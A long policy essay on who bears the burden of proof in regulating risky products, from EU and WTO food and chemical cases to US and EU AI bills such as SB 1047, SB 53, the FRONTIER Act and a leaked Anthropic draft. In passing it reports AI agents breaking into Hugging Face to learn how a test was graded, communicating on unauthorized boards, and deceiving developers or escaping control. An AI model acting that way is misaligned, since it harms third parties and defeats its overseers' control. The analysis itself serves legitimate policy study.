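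The court excluded hypothetical risks because nobody can prove that an additive is completely free of risk. If conjecture were enough, the EU could ban any additive it liked. The court did not require conclusive evidence because people might be harmed before the evidence arrived. A ban on the bread preservative would pass this test if the toxicologists had two careful animal studies, but not if they could say only that unfamiliar chemicals sometimes turn out to be harmful.

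The risk from virginiamycin was uncertain, and the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The case was difficult because the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The judges allowed the EU to depart from this advice only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. This requirement protects against officials who ignore inconvenient experts, but it also makes judges compare scientific arguments, which they may not do well.

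People can also use the precautionary principle to challenge measures they consider too weak. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because a field study had found a worker exposed to more than the acceptable level. European pesticide law puts the burden on the company to show that its product is not harmful, so a serious doubt counted against the approval. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the court's approach in such cases as based on quantitative thresholds. Thresholds give judges something definite to check, but they are less useful for dangers that nobody can measure.

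### Beef hormones and provisional measures

The EU had less success before the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the United States and Canada challenged its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Under WTO rules, a country may choose a high level of health protection, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban. The EU's general studies suggested that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine the risk from residues in meat, and the EU had no assessment for one of the six hormones.

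The Appellate Body did not require proof that the meat was dangerous. It held that a risk need not reach any minimum size and that a government may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. It rejected the lower panel's view that the EU had to justify its ban from the start. The EU had to answer only after the complaining countries had presented a plausible case that the ban broke the rules. Science can never rule out all harm from any substance, but the Appellate Body did not count this "theoretical uncertainty" as a risk to be assessed.

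WTO rules also let a government adopt a provisional measure when the science is too incomplete for a proper assessment. The government must base the measure on the information it has, look for better evidence, and review the measure within a reasonable time. These conditions address the complaint that uncertainty can keep a precaution in place forever.

The EU had not relied on this rule, because it regarded its ban as permanent. After losing, it kept the ban and accepted American and Canadian tariffs on its exports. In 2003 it reclassified the ban on five of the hormones as provisional. When the dispute returned to the Appellate Body in 2008, the judges could not determine whether the new version complied. Failing to meet the burden of proof therefore cost the EU money but did not make it admit the beef.

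The Appellate Body declined to say whether the precautionary principle was binding in international law generally. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it is, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate AI because of the possibility of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right that governments must act, a government could claim to have done so by funding research or requiring incident reports, so the obligation would not settle how strict the rules should be.

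### Laws that make the producer supply the evidence

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of a popular drug for throat infections. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 patients.

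In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could start selling it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. This moved the burden of producing evidence to the company, but the default was still to allow the sale. The 1962 reform gave the FDA 180 days and required controlled trials showing that the drug works. It also required FDA approval before sale, so a drug could no longer reach the market simply because the FDA had missed its deadline.

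The FDA doesn't require a drug to be harmless. It may approve a cancer treatment with severe side effects if the benefits to patients outweigh them. The law also lets companies give unapproved drugs to volunteers in supervised trials, so they can gather the evidence they need before selling them. If a technology couldn't be tested on a small scale, its developers couldn't gather evidence for approval this way.

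The EU's main chemicals law, the 2006 REACH regulation, has a rule headed "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information about its properties and hazards. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Rothschild writes that the vast majority of chemicals used in the United States, by contrast, have never been tested for safety.

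Under REACH, a company must supply data to register a chemical, but it does not generally have to prove that the chemical is safe. Once the chemical is registered, the company may sell it, and authorities that want to restrict it normally have to show an unacceptable risk. The company therefore has the burden of production and the regulator has the burden of persuasion. The EU can put the most worrying substances, such as some that cause cancer, on a special list. To use a listed substance, a company must get permission by showing either that it can control the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

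### When only one side has the facts

In 1995, after France announced a new series of underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case from 1974. The proceedings raised the difficulty of proving something about an opponent's secret activities. The judges refused the request by twelve votes to three because the earlier case had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

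Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He observed that when a country complains of possible irreversible damage to the environment, the country causing the danger may hold most of the information needed to prove it. He thought the law could not protect the environment without a principle to address this problem, and he relied on the precautionary principle. In his view, New Zealand had presented enough evidence for the case to proceed, and France should then have had to answer it.

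His dissent was not binding, but its argument is strong. A right to see the evidence, like the one the parents had in *Schaffer*, is usually a better solution than shifting the burden, which can make an innocent party lose while the facts stay hidden. New Zealand, however, had no right to inspect France's test site, and a nuclear power can refuse to release its records.

### Why some measures failed

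The table sets the rulings and laws side by side.

| Case or law | Who bears the burden | Standard | Default | Did the measure survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US, 1976 | Regulator | Significant risk, combining probability and severity | Lead stays in petrol | Yes |
| Benzene, US, 1980 | Regulator | Significant risk, more likely than not | The old limit stays | No |
| Asbestos, US, 1991 | Regulator | Unreasonable risk that no milder measure could deal with | Products stay on sale | Mostly not |
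| Methylene chloride, US, under the 2016 law | Regulator | Unreasonable risk, leaving costs aside | Retail sales continue | Yes |
| Virginiamycin, EU, 2002 | Regulator | A scientific assessment of a risk that is more than hypothetical | The additive stays on sale | Yes |
| Beef hormones, WTO, 1998 | Complaining countries first, then the EU | A risk assessment that reasonably supports the ban | The EU must lift the ban or face tariffs | No, but the EU kept it |
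| New drugs, US, since 1962 | Producer | Adequate safety tests and controlled trials of effectiveness | The drug stays off the market | Still in force |
| REACH, EU, since 2006 | Producer for data, regulator for most restrictions | Required data, then unacceptable risk | No sale without data; sale continues without proof of risk | Still in force |

The three measures failed for reasons other than uncertainty about the harm. OSHA lost because it had made no finding about the size of the risk at the existing limit. The EU's hormone ban failed because there was no assessment of the risk in question. The EPA had good evidence that asbestos was dangerous, but it had not assessed the alternatives or the substitutes, and for products such as pipe the cost was out of proportion to the lives saved.

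A regulator can often supply a missing finding or assessment, as OSHA eventually did for benzene, but a measure that costs far too much for what it achieves should stay rejected. Supplying the missing work takes time, and who bears the risk in the meantime depends on which rule applies by default. American workers were exposed under the old benzene limit for seven more years, while the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef stayed in place.

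A government would therefore need more than the two animal studies to defend its ban on the bread preservative in court. It should estimate how many people the preservative might harm at the doses they actually eat, and how many would become ill from mouldy bread under a ban. It should also compare the ban with a warning label or a lower permitted dose. Under a law like the one for new drugs, the company would have to do much of this work before it sold any bread containing the preservative.

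## How AI laws and bills assign the burden

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have treated AI developers somewhat more like drug makers, who have to test their products before selling them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The American laws and bills that followed mostly require developers to provide information and leave the government to show that a model is dangerous. They differ a good deal in how much the government must show and in whether people can use the model in the meantime.

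### SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

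Opponents said the bill asked developers to prove the unprovable, but a developer would not have needed permission to release a model. If the state thought a company had broken the law, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court, which could have compared the company's safety plan with those of its competitors. As with most chemicals under REACH, the company would have had to produce the evidence, and the state would have had to make the case for stopping it.

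Earlier versions were stricter, asking developers for "reasonable assurance" of safety and making them certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it called the catastrophes "still hypothetical" and proposed holding companies responsible for actual ones. In August 2024 legislators dropped the perjury clause and settled on a standard of reasonable care. They also limited the main civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

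That month Zoe Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and that the bill relied on safety standards nobody had written yet. The second objection is stronger, because a company can't tell whether a risk is unreasonable if nobody knows how to measure it. The first is a weaker reason to reject the whole bill, since the required assessments would have produced some of the missing evidence.

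In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not say that the danger had to be proved first. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. That objection is a reason to cover more models, and it supports a veto only if a partial law would make people careless. Newsom also wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He didn't say how much analysis would be enough, but he asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* shaped the next bill.

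### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

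A developer therefore has to tell the public what it is doing about the risk, but doesn't have to show that the risk is low. A company that publishes an honest account of a dangerous model and follows its own plan has complied, and can keep selling the model. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. This suggests that complying took these companies little extra effort, but also that the law changed less than its supporters might have hoped.

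In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safety measures, since they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check what the companies say. Several of the writers had worked on the *California Report*, which first proposed this approach, so they are partly judging their own idea. They still find important gaps, and say California needs more people who can evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will take over AI research.

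Part of the problem is how SB 53 defines incidents. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to provide early warnings should clearly cover an attack by 700 agents on another company.

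Ziosi and colleagues also report that some once-hypothetical risks are now documented concerns. Models have found previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. These cases make part of what Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in 2024 outdated, though they are still not evidence of mass casualties.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and signed it that December. Unlike SB 53, it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

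### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws. According to LawAI, he looked for a Democratic partner for months before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, had signed the letter against SB 1047, but he urged Congress in a press release from Obernolte's office to act "before this technology outruns us".

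In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will then control both houses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has one test for assessing a developer's safeguards and another for stopping a model. The first applies to companies that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each has to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

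The bill defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. Help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available, so the bill includes a version of the marginal-risk test.

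The first test turns the comparison of expected costs into a legal standard, but a model can pass it without safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose a model would bring $60 billion of benefits and has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. A further safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected damage, but the model passes without it. The verifier should therefore also check whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

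If the safeguards fail the test, the company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the problem, and the Commerce Department receives a report within 30 days. The bill sets fines for withholding records or misleading the government, but none for failing the assessment. It leaves the department to decide by regulation when the company must take corrective action. The verifier, however, loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the company did not carry out.

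To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce has to find an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
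3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

The government carries the burden of proof, but the model stays suspended while the government tries to meet it. If the Secretary uses all the time available, the suspension can last 135 days before anyone has to make a fresh finding. The hearing takes place inside the department that issued the order, before an officer the Secretary may choose. A company can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It can also challenge a final order, but judges may overturn that order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so they would usually uphold a reasonable decision even if they disagreed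 with it.

The renewal rule addresses Thierer's and Wildavsky's worry that a precaution can outlast the reasons for it. At each renewal, the government has to make its case again, with whatever it has learned since. WTO rules on provisional health measures also require a review, but set no fixed deadline.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal yet because verifiers can update their methods as models change. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that the office in charge will be too weak. It also points out that officials may raise, but not lower, the amount of computing that brings a model under the law. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

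A clause would stop states from filling that gap by imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic published its own proposals and called for moving "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been sending to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main test. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to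 come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The size of the harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the Secretary of Commerce could not stop a model without first convincing a judge.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
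| What Commerce must show | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent one |
| How the evidence is judged | Commerce holds a hearing, and courts later check that its decision was reasonable | The judge decides every question independently |
| While the case continues | The model is suspended | The model stays in use until the judge rules |
| Who checks the developer | Verifiers that Commerce has licensed | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |

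The draft also requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (Chen Yuli 陈玉立, 2026). An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell Commerce. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other federal body could suspend a model. If Commerce doesn't sue or loses its suit, the model stays in use.

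Critics thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI objects that the draft would override many state safety laws without creating a federal system that can change over time.

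Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft requires the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not, at that stage, the harm that could come from leaving the model alone. In practice, a judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would almost certainly take those deaths into account anyway. The omission matters more in doubtful cases, where the judge may give more weight to the developer's certain losses than to a possible catastrophe.

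Chen makes a different criticism, that no AI incident disclosed so far would have met the draft's conditions. This wrongly judges the conditions by past damage, when they concern what a model might do next. An incident that does little damage can still reveal a large risk. The break-in at Hugging Face cost far less than $1 billion, but Commerce could have argued that agents that would do that might do something much worse. It is unclear whether a judge would have agreed without an earlier catastrophe as evidence.

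### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later in remarks quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs it. He compared the procedure to the emergency powers in workplace safety and chemicals law. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

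The thresholds come from California's SB 53, which uses them to decide which risks a company must report on. Setting a threshold high in that law means the public gets less information, but in a rule about stopping models it can leave a dangerous model in use. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for both reporting and stopping models, so it has this problem too.

Cimino's concern about abuse is reasonable. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Kaplow's best argument for a demanding standard of proof was that a government may use its powers against people it dislikes, and a blacklisted company has good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim accepts that this fear explains the draft but thinks Anthropic put its own protection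 ahead of the public's.

Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace and chemical dangers are a poor comparison for irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He says the government has already done this once, to Anthropic's Fable 5, without proper procedure. He also points out that the workplace safety law allows a court to issue a temporary restraining order without telling the employer beforehand.

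That law offers a better compromise than either bill. An order issued without notice lasts at most five days, so officials can act at once but must soon defend their evidence before an independent judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may have to wait 45 days for a judge to look at the evidence. Anthropic's draft puts the delay on the public, which isn't protected until the judge has acted.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law, to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that CEO Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes, had not read the text himself and thought his team had gone beyond its task.

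By then Amodei had published new principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers stopping at signs of trouble, by choice or because the law requires it. A rule based on that idea would let the government act much earlier than the draft does. Parekh reports that Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Such a limit would presumably apply to every leading developer, without anyone having to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

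### What "imminent" excludes

Both federal proposals require an imminent risk, and that requirement may matter more than who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone release a deadly virus during the two years it is on sale, with the risk spread evenly over that time. The chance in any one week is about one in 2,000. The total risk may be large enough to justify a restriction, but officials could not say in any week that an attack was imminent.

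A model that behaves well until it is strong enough to escape human control raises a harder problem. Before that point the danger is not imminent, and afterwards a government order to stop the model may come too late to work.

The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves some room to avoid this, because it requires the *risk*, not the harm, to be present or impending. A judge could hold that the risk is present as soon as the model has the dangerous ability, even if an attack may be a year away. The judges in the leaded petrol case similarly held that something can endanger people before it hurts anyone. But the word "imminent" would then exclude very little, since almost any catastrophic risk from an existing model would be present. A judge who assumes that Congress meant the word to matter may therefore require the harm itself to be close.

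The laws that Cimino mentioned avoid the difficulty by defining imminence by how long their ordinary procedures take. A workplace danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before normal enforcement could remove it. The chemicals law treats a risk as imminent if it is likely to cause injury before the EPA could finish an ordinary rule. Less urgent dangers go through the ordinary procedures. Neither AI proposal gives the government an ordinary procedure for taking a dangerous model off the market, so the government would have to wait until a serious danger became urgent before removing the model.

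METR concluded from Anthropic's risk report that the risk was probably low but the evidence inadequate. The same evidence would lead to opposite outcomes depending on who bears the burden of proof. Under the affirmative safety system that Wasil and colleagues propose, Anthropic would have failed to make its case and could not go ahead. Under either federal proposal, the government would have failed to make its case, and the models would stay in use.

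Congress could keep an emergency test but tie it to the last good opportunity to prevent the harm. If a company were about to let people download a model, officials would have to show that the release posed a material risk of catastrophe and that nobody could recall the copies afterwards. They would not have to predict when someone would misuse the model. This would make the emergency power easier to abuse, since it is easier to argue that a decision is irreversible than that a disaster is days away. Quick review by a judge would therefore be even more important.

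### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations has *systemic risk*, roughly the potential for serious and widespread harm. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the presumption stands.

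The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release. A developer that loses the argument about systemic risk therefore takes on extra duties but does not face a ban. This makes the crude computing threshold easier to accept, and the same is true of the process rules that Casper and colleagues want.

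If evaluating a model gives the Commission a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. The Act also lets the Commission order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission doesn't have to show that the danger is imminent. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has a non-emergency power that the American proposals lack, although officials still have to supply the evidence before they use it.

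### Proof after the harm

Anthropic's 2024 letter favoured making companies pay for actual catastrophes. This deters companies only if victims can win in court, and it can be very difficult to prove how an AI system came to cause an injury. The European Commission tried to address this problem in its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. A victim with a plausible claim could have asked a court to make the company disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that a company's proven fault had caused what the AI did, unless the company showed otherwise.

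The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains some of the same ideas. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the victim has shown that they are likely. Like the parents in *Schaffer v. Weast*, the victim gets help with the evidence but still has to make a case.

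The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In an ordinary California civil case, the party making such a claim must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. The state does not need to estimate the chance of a future catastrophe, because the attack has already happened.

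It still has to address what OpenAI could have known beforehand. The agents' use of unauthorized message boards in the two months before the attack may help the state, though OpenAI could answer that passing messages is very different from breaking into another company. The outcome may depend largely on how generally the court describes the event. Few people would have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was graded, but it was much easier to foresee that agents trained to hack might escape and hack somebody.

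Both federal proposals also use the word "foreseeable", and officials would have to show that a risk was foreseeable before anything had gone wrong. The companies' own warnings may make this easier. TechSpot notes that Anthropic's preliminary prospectus for investors highlighted the risk that AI could end humanity. A company that has published such a warning would struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. But a general warning is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and if courts treat warnings as admissions, companies may stop giving them.

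Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay. If a company worth $200 billion risks causing $1,000 billion of damage, its owners can lose at most a fifth of that amount, so they have too little reason to prevent it. For harms on that scale, a government that relies on lawsuits accepts much more risk than it would if the company had to bear the whole loss.
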